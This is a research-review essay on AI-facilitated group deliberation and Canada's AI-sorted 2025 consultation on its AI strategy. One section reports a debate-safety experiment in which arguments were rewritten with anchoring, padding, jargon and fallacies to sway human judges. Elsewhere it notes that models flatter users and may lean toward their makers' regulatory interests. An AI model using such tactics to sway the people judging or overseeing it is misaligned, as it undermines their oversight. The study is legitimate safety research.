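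Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the favourable facts it mentioned and subtracted the unfavourable ones. Eldoron would have won in 63% of the groups with the AI. Most of those groups chose a different city, so people who share a strong first impression may not follow the balance of pros and cons even after the relevant facts have been mentioned. A tilted record might also have little effect on them. The researchers did not test this directly, because they neither varied the facilitator's scoreboard nor measured its accuracy.

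*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* found a large effect in a similar task, in which 138 groups of three had to identify the best of three job candidates. In some groups, a GPT-5 facilitator that hadn't been told who the best candidate was summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too quickly. All three members chose correctly in 33% of the groups without a facilitator and 57% of those with one.

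Members' starting positions may explain why the two experiments had different results. In the city task, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong answer, while in the hiring task each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had no shared favourite. The experiments also used different models and instructions. The facilitator in the hiring task didn't make members' contributions more equal in length.

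The hiring result supports the use of facilitators, but it also shows that a facilitator can change many decisions without favouring any option. The researchers could call the change an improvement because the task had a correct answer. A consultation on whether to license AI developers has no known correct answer to check against, so a shift of the same size would be much harder to judge.

A group's hierarchy can also limit what a facilitator achieves. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each of three senior members and one junior who held the minority position. The final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. An AI that argued against the majority improved satisfaction, and one that relayed the junior's messages increased participation, but neither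 changed the decisions. The seniors discounted messages that they thought came from a machine. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

An AI may also influence people before the discussion begins. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had some participants talk to a chatbot about a policy for seven minutes before they discussed it in groups of three. The chatbot asked questions and was told to stay neutral. These participants' group discussions were of moderately higher quality than those in the control group, according to an AI judge whose scores the researchers checked against human ones. People who had used the chatbot changed their opinions mainly after talking to it, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion. An evaluation that begins when the group meets would therefore miss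 much of the change.

Research on longer discussions among citizens provides some reassurance. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that manages video discussions automatically. It cites a randomised Finnish trial in which opinions shifted by similar amounts on the platform, in video meetings with a human moderator, and in person. A trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. The platform manages speaking turns and doesn't push for consensus, so it has fewer opportunities to influence a group than the chatbots in the charity experiment. However, it can privately suggest that a participant raise one of the least-discussed arguments. This is fair only if the software correctly identifies which arguments people have already made.

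### Judging a debate between AIs

An official who reads an argument record after a consultation closes is in a different position from the participants, and an experiment on "AI safety via debate" is more relevant to that official. Under this proposal for supervising AI, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope the truth will be easier to defend than a falsehood.

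*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on whether the style of an argument could sway the judge of a debate. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits, and in each one, one AI accused the culprit while the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to repeat an early claim as an anchor, add length, use jargon, or include logical fallacies. They applied each method to the truthful side in some debates and to the false side in others. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus for a correct answer.

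Across all four methods, the rewriting moved judgements towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Participants chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when its arguments had been rewritten, and 50% of the time when its opponent's had been. The reported shift is half that gap because it is measured from the midpoint between the two.

None of the four methods had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 points for length. The longer version also contained an extra supporting reason, so it partly tested the effect of having more arguments.

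Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had been manipulated. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but people who already found an argument unconvincing may also have been more likely to call it biased.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and second in the other two, so the gap could mean that one pair was easier.

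The 8.6-point shift probably overstates the effect of ordinary differences in style, because the researchers screened the rewritten debates before the experiment. They showed each one to six language models and kept it only if the rewriting had moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version.

Judging a debate also differs from taking part in a consultation. The judges chose between two suspects, had no personal stake beyond the bonus, and could not ask questions or propose a third suspect. Consultation participants can add an option, correct a misreading of their post, and hold out for what they want. They also disagree about values, which no evidence in a story can settle.

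An official reading a finished record is more like one of the judges, seeing arguments that somebody else has selected and worded, and often unable to easily question the people who made them. The experiment therefore gives some reason to worry about software that makes one side's arguments longer or more technical. It gives much less evidence about software that leaves arguments out, because both sides in the experiment always had the chance to make their case.

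### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly altered the labels in an argument record and then measured whether the group's decision changed. The search for such a study found none, but it was incomplete, especially for D-Agree and other systems based on issues, ideas, pros and cons, so one may exist.

The simplest version would test readers. Researchers could collect a few hundred real posts about licensing AI developers and have people label them carefully to produce an accurate record. They would then make copies with one change each, such as omitting a third of the cons of licensing, attaching those cons to the liability proposal, or merging registration into licensing. Readers would divide 100 points among the options before and after reading one version of the record. Others would read the original posts instead, to show what people conclude without the record.

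Each kind of error should affect a different option in different copies. If readers turn against licensing when its pros are missing and towards it when its cons are missing, the errors are very probably responsible. If their views shift the same way in both cases, the posts may be more persuasive on one side.

A second version would test live groups. Some would have no facilitator, some would have one working from accurate labels, and the rest would have the same facilitator working from altered labels. Comparing the first two would show the effect of facilitation itself, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the labeling errors. The researchers should also count the new arguments about each option, because a facilitator's prompts could change the discussion even if the final vote stays the same.

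The live version would need nearly 2,000 people per condition. If half the groups choose licensing when the labels are accurate, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% would require about 390 groups of five in each condition. In the second charity study, each charity's share came from about 75 groups per condition. The test with individual readers would need only about 390 people per version for a yes-or-no choice, and perhaps fewer if it used the 100 points and adjusted for each reader's first answer.

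Removing a third of the cons would show whether a record tilted that badly can change a decision, but not whether existing software does so. To test existing software, the researchers would have to run a real discussion classifier on the posts, measure its errors for each option, and include its uncorrected record as one of the versions.

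## What happened when Canada used AI to sort a consultation on AI?

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public what its next national AI strategy should contain, then used four language models to sort the answers. The system grouped answers by theme and did not record arguments, so the case is more relevant to omission and framing than to errors in linking a reason to an idea. It still matters here because the companies that made the models had a stake in AI policy.

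### The consultation and the summary

The Government of Canada (2025) announced the consultation and a task force of experts on 26 September. An online survey ran from 1 to 31 October, and the 28 task force members wrote 32 reports. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, released its summary of the survey and the reports on 2 February 2026.

According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. That averages fewer than six responses per participant and about 2,500 per question.

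ISED analysed the responses with SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that detects keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built what it called a classification pipeline around four models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The pipeline cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. ISED also classified them by question, policy area and sentiment. Sentiment was the closest category to pros and cons, but it is a poor substitute for them. For example, a complaint that Canada is falling behind because the federal government won't pay for data centres is negative in tone but supports faster AI development.

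Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said in December 2025 that the platform was translating the comments as well as summarising them, Global News reported. Translation can change the wording of a response before the software labels it, but ISED's description of its method doesn't cover that step.

Human reviewers checked the work at several stages to ensure "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". ISED then drafted the summary from the pipeline's output, paraphrasing some of it and copying some directly. It treated the expert reports the same way, and described the result as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

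A 90% success rate would leave up to about 6,460 responses wrongly handled, but ISED didn't define success. It might mean that the software put 90% of responses in some category, right or wrong, or that reviewers accepted 90% of the labels they saw. The second measure would be closer to precision, but anchoring could inflate it, as it probably did for the British government's CAT. Neither would measure the software's recall.

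Outside research experts suggested using the task force reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". ISED didn't explain how this worked. If the models looked for points that an expert had also raised, the method would have helped find some rare opinions, but not those that no expert shared.

### What ISED published and what it left out

ISED released all 32 expert reports, the 26 questions, the names of the models, and the public's responses without names. The open-data record for the responses, ISED (2026), has the same date as the summary.

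The summary contains no count for any theme. It also leaves out the prompts, how ISED combined the four models' answers, how much weight it gave to organisations, and how many responses people checked. Readers cannot tell which sentences a model wrote. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit gives an example in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep AI talent, but did not say who they were or how many. When BetaKit later asked the minister's office how the government had weighted the responses, a spokesperson pointed to the summary and the data file but did not comment on the weighting.

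The undisclosed method was at the centre of the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost's wider criticism in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. Attard-Frost argued that scientific peer reviewers would severely scrutinise the method, because nobody outside ISED knew the prompts, classification criteria, thresholds or validation procedure. Nor had ISED explained why it needed four models. The summary addresses none of these points, so the criticism holds. However, even if ISED published the prompts, it would take a blind comparison to show how accurate the labels were.

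The legal scholar Teresa Scassa gave ISED more credit in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. She wrote that it would be astonishing if governments had not already used generative AI on consultations, probably without disclosing it. ISED had disclosed its use and released the data at once, so critics could test the summary without a long wait for access to information. She also warned that describing a technological method can create a misleading impression of objectivity. ISED's use of the word "unbiased" is an example, because it published no test of bias.

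### Did the summary invent a consensus?

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, uploaded the 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. He compared the results with the government's summary and concluded in *An Illusion of Consensus* that ISED had softened the experts' advice. His main example is regulation. Nearly all the experts thought people must trust AI before they will adopt it. But some wanted to regulate quickly, while others warned that overly broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. ISED's summary of the expert reports describes "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulatory frameworks but doesn't mention this disagreement.

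Geist also relied on AI summaries, which weakens his evidence. He asked for disagreements as well, whereas ISED used its models to identify common themes. The difference between the summaries could come partly from these instructions, since a model will usually find disagreements when asked for them and is less likely to report them when asked for common themes. Even so, a list of common themes would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the experts agreed.

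A check without AI supports him. For BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, a reporter read all 348 pages of the expert reports and found that most experts wanted to move quickly, but their ideas on how varied widely and sometimes conflicted. BetaKit similarly quotes Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser who looked through some of the reports, as writing that the diagnosis was often "remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not". Neither reader counted how many experts took each side on regulation.

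Some of Geist's other examples are weaker. He wrote that some experts preferred government purchasing to grants and that the summary "simply doesn't engage with the issue". But ISED did report that experts wanted the government to act as an early customer and to simplify its purchasing. It left out the criticism that grants shield firms from the market.

ISED's own text offers firmer evidence of softening, because it requires no second summary. The findings from the public survey differ in tone from the conclusion a few pages later:

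| Subject | Findings from the survey | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Stakeholders "were divided" between optimism and scepticism | Respondents and stakeholders emphasised "a balanced approach" |
| Helping AI companies grow | "Skepticism runs deep", and many warned of a bubble | "Opinion was clear" that growth requires support, mentorship and government purchasing |
| Public trust | Many wanted strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties | "General consensus" on transparency, accountability and robust governance, backed by certification, audits and AI literacy |

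The phrase "opinion was clear" in ISED's conclusion does not convey the deep scepticism in the findings, though a conclusion has to be shorter than the findings and ISED noted there that it was not giving a detailed view.

Scassa called the agreement on certification, audits and literacy a "rather convenient consensus", because the government was probably already heading towards such soft measures. She found calls for stronger regulation throughout the findings, but only "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks in the conclusion. She slightly overstates the change, since the conclusion also lists strict liability laws under security.

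ISED also received close to 300 policy papers and letters outside the survey, from individuals, academics, businesses, government organisations and non-government organisations. Its summary leaves out those from individuals and academics.

### What a keyword count can show

In April 2026, BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers. Its staff listed keywords for four themes and used a short program to find them in the responses. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries, harms in 34.6%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided.

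Keywords show what people wrote about, but not which side they took. "Regulation will drive away investment" and "investment in AI is a waste of money" would both count towards economic growth if its keyword list included "investment". "Privacy fears are exaggerated" would count as a mention of harm.

The near tie also depends on what BetaKit counted. Growth words appeared more than 89,000 times in total and words about ethical harms more than 65,000 times, a lead of over a third for growth. Some of that lead may come from the wording of the survey. "Industry" and "sector" were among the most common word families, and both appear in several of the questions. Another possible distortion is that one question asks about the "business enabling environment", which a crude search would count as a mention of environmental harm. BetaKit published only examples of its keywords, so readers can't check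 whether the survey's wording affected the counts.

ISED's list of themes follows the order of the survey's eight policy areas, so AI adoption's second place doesn't indicate a ranking. BetaKit read it as one when it also suggested that productivity mattered less to the public than the summary implied.

None of the 26 questions mentions climate, energy or water, yet about a quarter of entries contained words that BetaKit associated with environmental harm. Many people probably raised the subject unprompted, but the form also seems to have shown suggestions below the questions, which could have prompted some of them. ISED's list of the questions omits these suggestions. Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reproduces one set, which includes "first-mover advantage".

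### The government's reply

Solomon answered critics at a hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 5 February 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026). Luc Thériault, an opposition member, pointed out that the survey had accepted anonymous responses, so people could have flooded it with AI-generated text. He also quoted Jonathan Roberge, a professor who compared an AI report on AI to a dog chewing its own tail.

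Solomon replied that AI had reduced eight months of work to eight days. He said the software had run on a government system under government rules, and that "real humans" had taken part. He also said that the AI summaries "were not determinative", that anyone could read the responses online, and that he and his team had read the expert reports themselves.

That last point is a good answer to Geist, since a softened summary would not mislead a minister who had read the originals. But it doesn't apply to the public's responses. Solomon contrasted the two, saying AI had helped the government "go through the 11,300 comments", and he did not claim that anyone had read them all. The public therefore depended far more than the experts did on the models to get its views to the government.

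His statement that the summaries did not determine the strategy is plausible, because the government kept consulting for months. But nobody outside the government can check it without knowing what else the officials used. Thériault presented no evidence of a flood of fake responses, and Solomon did not describe any check that would have detected one.

### Four places where a tilt could have entered

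The survey questions could have tilted the result before anyone answered. *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), an open letter to ministers, objected to "leading language, predetermined framing" and a preference for business interests. The list of questions partly supports this complaint. Fourteen of the 26 concern research, adoption, commercialisation and the growth of AI companies, while three concern safety and public trust. One asks what would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium". No question asks whether the government should promote AI adoption at all, so opponents had to object in response to a question that assumed it should. However, one question openly asked which regulations were needed, and people could write freely in the text boxes.

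The respondents were also not a random sample of Canadians. Scassa notes that a one-month deadline favours people with time and resources. The signatories of the open letter refused to take part. Their letter is dated 6 November, after the survey had closed, so its effect on the number of responses is unclear. Critics of the process then organised their own People's Consultation on AI, which drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*.

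The submission from CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, recommended existing standards and continuous testing over "rigid checklists". ISED published no weights for the responses, so readers can't tell how much a submission like this counted compared with one person's answer.

The published profile of respondents doesn't show who dominated. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* lists information technology first among the sectors represented, with 35% of the 1,860 participants who named a sector. Those 645 people were under 6% of everyone who took part, and the participants who didn't name a sector may have worked in any field. Quebec accounts for 7.6% of the 3,132 participants who gave a location, though more than a fifth of Canadians live there.

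The classifier could have missed themes or misread responses, and using four models would not remove mistakes that all four make. Outsiders cannot estimate how often either happened without a recall figure for each theme or each side of a debate.

Finally, officials decided what to put in the summary and how to word it. The change from "skepticism runs deep" to "opinion was clear" arose either at this stage or in the text the models supplied. Because ISED didn't mark the copied passages, a reader can't tell whether a person or a model wrote either phrase.

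### Why the published evidence can't separate the four

An invented example shows how much of the effect outsiders could measure. Suppose they want to know why support for binding AI rules looks weaker in a summary than in the country:

| Stage | Support for binding rules | Could an outsider measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| All Canadians, answering a neutral question | 60% | Yes, with a poll |
| The participants, answering a neutral question | 52% | No |
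| The participants, answering the actual questions | 45% | Yes, by reading a sample of the published responses |
| The responses as the models labelled them | 41% | Only if the government released the labels |
| The impression that readers take from the summary | 30% | Roughly, by asking readers |

Support falls by 30 points in total. A poll and a careful reading of the responses would show that 15 points were lost before the software processed the responses and 15 afterwards. They would not show how much of the first loss came from the questions and how much from the choice of respondents, or how much of the second came from the models and how much from the officials. The models might even have lowered the figure by 20 points and the officials raised it by five.

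The government could have isolated the effect of the questions only by giving randomly chosen participants a different version of the survey. Even then, the first two causes might overlap, because people who dislike the questions may decide not to answer. BetaKit's count measures words rather than positions, so it doesn't provide the middle figure of 45% for any real policy.

ISED's release of the responses was therefore valuable, but it allows only a partial test. A summary that appears tilted could also accurately reflect answers that the survey had already shaped.

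### Companies with a stake in the answers

All four companies whose models ISED used stood to gain or lose from Canadian AI policy. Cohere, which is based in Toronto, had the closest ties to the government. *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, on openparliament.ca, records that an opposition member in the same hearing raised the $240 million the government had given Cohere for a data centre. Solomon said he was proud of the investment and that the government had also signed a memorandum of understanding with the company to use Canadian technology. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, sat in the task force's group on safe AI and public trust.

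One company thus received public money, had an executive advising on the strategy, and supplied a model that sorted the public's views on that strategy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had different interests, because new Canadian rules could have applied to them and they could have lost customers under a policy of buying Canadian.

This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that any model favoured its maker. ISED built and ran the pipeline, and nothing published suggests that a company influenced the prompts or the results. Combining rivals' models may also limit bias. If Cohere's model tended to favour Canadian suppliers, the three American models probably wouldn't. But all four companies sell AI, so their models might all lean towards lighter regulation, and training could produce that slant without anyone intending it.

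Researchers could test for this by having each model label the same responses about regulation and comparing the results with labels from people who hadn't seen the models' output. ISED has published no such comparison. Attard-Frost's complaint that three of the four models were American is a good reason to ask where the data went, but it isn't evidence about whether the labels were right.

The government had a stake too. It had invested in Cohere and wanted more Canadians to use AI. It also chose the questions, the models and the wording of the summary. Replacing the companies' models with neutral software would change none of this.

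### The final strategy

The government published its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. In the foreword to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon wrote of the people consulted that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". The document doesn't report how many participants supported any measure or trace any measure to the responses.

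Several measures in the strategy match requests in the February summary, including free AI training, computing capacity under Canadian control, a certification scheme and more capital for growing companies. The strategy leaves out respondents' calls for strict liability laws and for creators' consent and compensation when AI companies use their work. It instead offers creators a $50 million programme to help them use AI. Fasken's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that the government announced no general AI statute. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist (2026) considered that choice justifiable but criticised the lack of clear transparency requirements.

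A softened summary might have made it easier to leave out stronger rules, but Solomon's existing view of regulation is a simpler explanation. He had begun the process by remarking that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation, and Geist found that view largely unchanged in the strategy. Solomon could have read a perfect summary and made the same choices. Global News also reported that he was still consulting in May 2026, so later meetings may have influenced the strategy more than the survey did.

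The government did keep the public's worries in its account of the consultation. Later in 2026, ISED opened another consultation, on whether AI companies should disclose more about their systems. Its discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, cites the October 2025 results, along with polls, as evidence that Canadians are concerned about privacy, lost jobs, false information and the environment. In it, ISED asks whether the government should respond with regulation, voluntary codes or other measures.

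## Is an AI more likely to tilt a discussion than a human facilitator?

A team of officials sorting Canada's 64,600 responses would also have had to choose which points to report and how to word them. People read samples, leave things out and disagree about labels. Two reviewers of the British benefits consultation chose identical themes for only 65% of responses, even though both started from the same suggestions. So flaws in an AI's record don't show that people would have made a better one.

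### What supporters expect from AI

Tessler and colleagues, several of whom helped build the Habermas Machine, start from what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A democratic process should ideally include many people, give them equal influence and have them think the issue through, but existing methods tend to achieve only two of these. An election includes everyone equally but requires no discussion. Anyone can join the discussion in an open online forum, but organised groups can dominate it. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens receives briefing materials and talks in moderated groups. Participants have equal influence and think the issue through, but there are few of them.

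Supporters think AI could remove the limit on how many people can deliberate together. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members and that even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people. AI could prompt participants to reflect, group and summarise thousands of contributions, and keep the discussion civil. Each extra participant would add some computing cost but almost no human work, and the cost of running a model for a given quality of output has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

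AI could also help people who find official language difficult. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a European project, iDem, that tested documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations. Between 92% and 96% of their sentences needed simplifying for readers such as migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities.

But AI may put other people off. Sharoff also describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That is a particular problem for a consultation on AI rules. People who distrust AI probably favour stricter rules, so using an AI facilitator could tilt the result by discouraging them from taking part.

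The argument that an AI would treat participants more equally is that it can apply the same instructions to every post, and organisers can publish the rule for weighing opinions. For example, organisers could change the voting rule in the Habermas Machine's simulated election to give minorities more weight, and anybody could see the change. A human mediator decides privately how much weight to give each opinion. However, the election is only as fair as the machine's predictions of members' votes, and Tessler and colleagues concede that these may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language.

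There is some evidence that AI can improve the quality of a discussion without changing its direction. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a language model suggested more considerate wording to people arguing about politics. The suggestions improved mutual understanding without measurably shifting anyone's views on policy.

Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that models flatter users, reflect the values of rich Western countries, underrepresent minority views and could weaken people's ability to reason for themselves. They say that parts of their proposal have worked in carefully designed settings, but not yet reliably elsewhere. Tessler and colleagues point out that it is already hard to check a statement based on 1,000 opinions, some of which the model might have invented. This weakens the claim that AI reads everything, because nobody can easily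 confirm it.

### What critics object to

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can help people deliberate but has doubts about a machine that generates consensus. Volpe questions what kind of agreement it produces, whether that agreement is morally inclusive, and what happens to people's autonomy.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue that the Habermas Machine misreads Habermas. In their account, he thought that people who argue in good faith must be open to reaching agreement, but not that deliberation should aim at consensus. Members of a Habermas Machine group never answer one another, so they can change their minds without defending a position or hearing an opponent's reply.

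This objection is weaker against a discussion classifier, because participants can still read and rebut one another's posts, and a list of pros and cons doesn't require anyone to agree. It applies more directly to D-Agree, whose facilitator uses the labels to guide people towards consensus.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue more broadly that AI depoliticises participation. It turns a conflict between groups with opposing interests into a technical problem, such as how to include more people or summarise faster. People then take part as individuals, through software, rather than through the parties, trade unions and social movements that could keep pressing their demands afterwards. An argument record could easily have this effect. If a union of 50,000 illustrators and one hobbyist both object to AI companies using artists' work, the record may show a single con with a count of two.

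But a human note-taker who used the same four labels would write the same entry. Oleart and Palomo Hernández direct much of their criticism at citizens' assemblies in general. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández says that many of his objections to the Habermas Machine also apply to other organised forums, although he thinks AI repeats or worsens the problems. Replacing the AI with a person would therefore not resolve the objections in either paper.

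*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* draws on these critics to make a more practical demand, that participants be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. Someone whose objection to licensing was filed under liability, for example, should be able to find it and have it moved. This matters for legitimacy as well as accuracy, because people may reasonably reject even a correct summary if they had no chance to challenge it. Reports written by officials often fail to meet this demand too. Software might meet it more easily, since it can store a link from every entry to the post behind it.

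### How far people tilt discussions

Some of the clearest evidence about human facilitators comes from a politics class at Yale. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) let 107 students set their own coursework by binding votes, after 15-minute discussions in 24 small groups, each with a moderator. Some moderators read out three neutral statements, while others read out three in favour of one option, nodded when students agreed and shook their heads when they didn't. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

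With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for a long final paper over a set of short ones. About 38% did so when the moderator argued for the long paper, and about 3% when the moderator argued for the short ones. In a second discussion, about exams, moderators who backed the unpopular option cut the popular option's share by about 20 percentage points. These results are less certain than the published significance levels suggest, because each moderator's script applied to a whole group but the analysis treated the students as separate observations.

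The researchers had told these moderators to take sides, so the experiment shows what a biased facilitator can do, but not how much bias facilitators usually have. This makes it a poor comparison for the charity experiment, in which nobody told the AI to favour a charity.

Some human facilitators take sides. One of the two researchers (Spada and Vreeland) watched moderators at budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and threaten participants. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe that assigned discussion leaders to groups at random. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between the leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' conclusions. But they also cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues, in which moderators kept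 their opinions to themselves, that found no robust difference between the effects of active and passive moderators.

People also produce records much like those of an AI that classifies discussion. At the European Union's citizens' panels, Oleart and Palomo Hernández saw facilitators summarise and categorise what participants said. The organisers then combined the groups' proposals into the list for the final vote. The two critics accept that the biases of facilitators and translators can affect the outcome.

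Few experiments compare human and automated facilitation directly. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned 671 people to an automated platform, a video meeting with a human moderator, or a face-to-face meeting with one. The researchers predicted that opinions would change by similar amounts in all three. That result would not show that any format is neutral, because opinions could also change by similar amounts if all three formats tilted people in the same direction.

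### Shared and independent tilt

Spada and Vreeland gave their moderators opposing scripts partly so that the experiment wouldn't change the coursework, and it didn't. The long paper got 17% of the vote in groups with neutral moderators, 3% where moderators argued against it and 38% where they argued for it. An equal mix of the three kinds of group would average about 19%, only two points from the neutral result. If every moderator had argued for the long paper, the shift would have been about 20 points.

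An AI model that handles every group resembles one script read everywhere. Suppose 100 groups discuss licensing for AI developers, and organisers combine the results. Suppose also that the available facilitators, human or AI, have tilts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two-thirds of them tilt a discussion by less than 5 points either way. With one facilitator per group, the typical tilt of the combined result is

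s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here s is the standard deviation for one facilitator, n is the number of groups, and ρ is the correlation between the tilts in different groups. ρ is 0 if the tilts are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For human facilitators, ρ is probably between 0 and 1, because they may share an employer, a training course or a political outlook.

| Groups | Unrelated tilts (ρ = 0) | Partly shared tilts (ρ = 0.2) | One model with the same tilt everywhere (ρ = 1) |
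|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

If 48% of participants really support licensing, a tilt of just over two points toward it creates a false majority. If there are 100 groups and the tilts follow a bell curve, the chance of a false majority is about 34% for the single model, 19% for facilitators whose tilts are partly shared, and 1 in 30,000 for facilitators whose tilts are unrelated.

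The model could still be the better choice if it is much less biased than the human facilitators. With 100 groups and a correlation of 0.2 between the facilitators, its typical tilt would have to be below 2.3 points, less than half of theirs. Nobody has measured both figures on the same discussions. On present evidence, an AI isn't clearly more likely than a person to tilt a single discussion, but any tilt it has is more likely to remain when the groups' results are combined.

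Using one model for every group can also repeat omissions. If the model fails to recognise a phrase, that phrase can go missing from every group's record, whereas separate note-takers would each have a chance to catch it.

Human errors cancel only when several people work independently and someone combines their results. If one official writes the final report, that official's tilt affects the whole consultation, however many facilitators worked on it. Errors also don't cancel when groups make separate decisions. Suppose 100 towns each vote on a local rule with 48% real support. With unrelated facilitators, about 34 towns will get the wrong result. With one shared model, there is a 34% chance that all 100 will get it wrong, and otherwise none will. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but with the shared model no town gets a different result that might make the others suspicious.

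### Who can notice and challenge an error

Everyone in a meeting can hear a facilitator argue for one side, but they may not object. None of the Yale students complained about the process, even in anonymous evaluations, and most recommended using it again. Participants in the charity experiment also preferred an AI facilitator, despite the apparent shift in money.

A missing or misplaced post is harder to notice. Its author can find the mistake if the organisers publish the record, but can't tell whether the software made one slip or drops most posts of that kind. Someone has to compare many posts with their labels to see a pattern. With human note-takers, differences between their notes can also hint at a mistake. If nine groups' notes contain objections to licensing and the tenth's contain none, an organiser may ask why. If one model missed the objections in all ten groups, there would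 be no such difference and the notes would look reliable.

Complaints are an unreliable guide to bias. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments with chatbots that were equally biased in opposite directions. People thought the one that agreed with them was unbiased and the one that disagreed was biased. A facilitator that leans towards the majority's view may therefore receive few complaints, most of them from people the organisers can dismiss as sore losers.

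Auditors, by contrast, can test a model more easily than a person. They can run it twice on the same posts, swapping the names of two options to see whether the labels change, whereas a person would remember the first attempt. One audit also covers every discussion that the model handles in the same way. If auditors could measure the model's tilt to within about one point, organisers could subtract it from a published count, leaving a smaller error than the 2.3 points in the table.

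Subtracting a measured bias from the results can't recover the arguments people would have made if the facilitator had asked different questions. Auditors also need access to the model and its instructions, and must repeat the work whenever the supplier updates either one. Participants usually have no such access. They can ask a human facilitator for an explanation on the spot, though the answer may be wrong or self-serving.

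### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about what to compare AI with. Enríquez and colleagues write that the real choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to keep people on social media. Oleart and Palomo Hernández compare it with public debate led by parties, unions and movements. A government planning a consultation has a narrower choice, between AI and whatever it would use otherwise. If officials would otherwise read 500 of 10,000 responses, software that processes all of them could find options they would miss, even if its labels are slightly biased. If the government can afford trained facilitators for a few dozen groups, AI would add much less. Enríquez and colleagues accept that good platform design without AI can support productive discussion at modest scale.

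No version of a discussion is obviously neutral. At Yale, the researchers randomly gave some groups a rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone speaks twice. In the discussion about papers, support for the less popular option was 17 points higher in those groups, almost as large an effect as a moderator had by arguing for it. The rule had no clear effect in the discussion about exams. If the rule protected a minority from pressure, the groups without it were the tilted ones. When an AI facilitator encourages quiet members to speak and the vote changes, it is similarly unclear whether the AI tilted the outcome or corrected an existing tilt.

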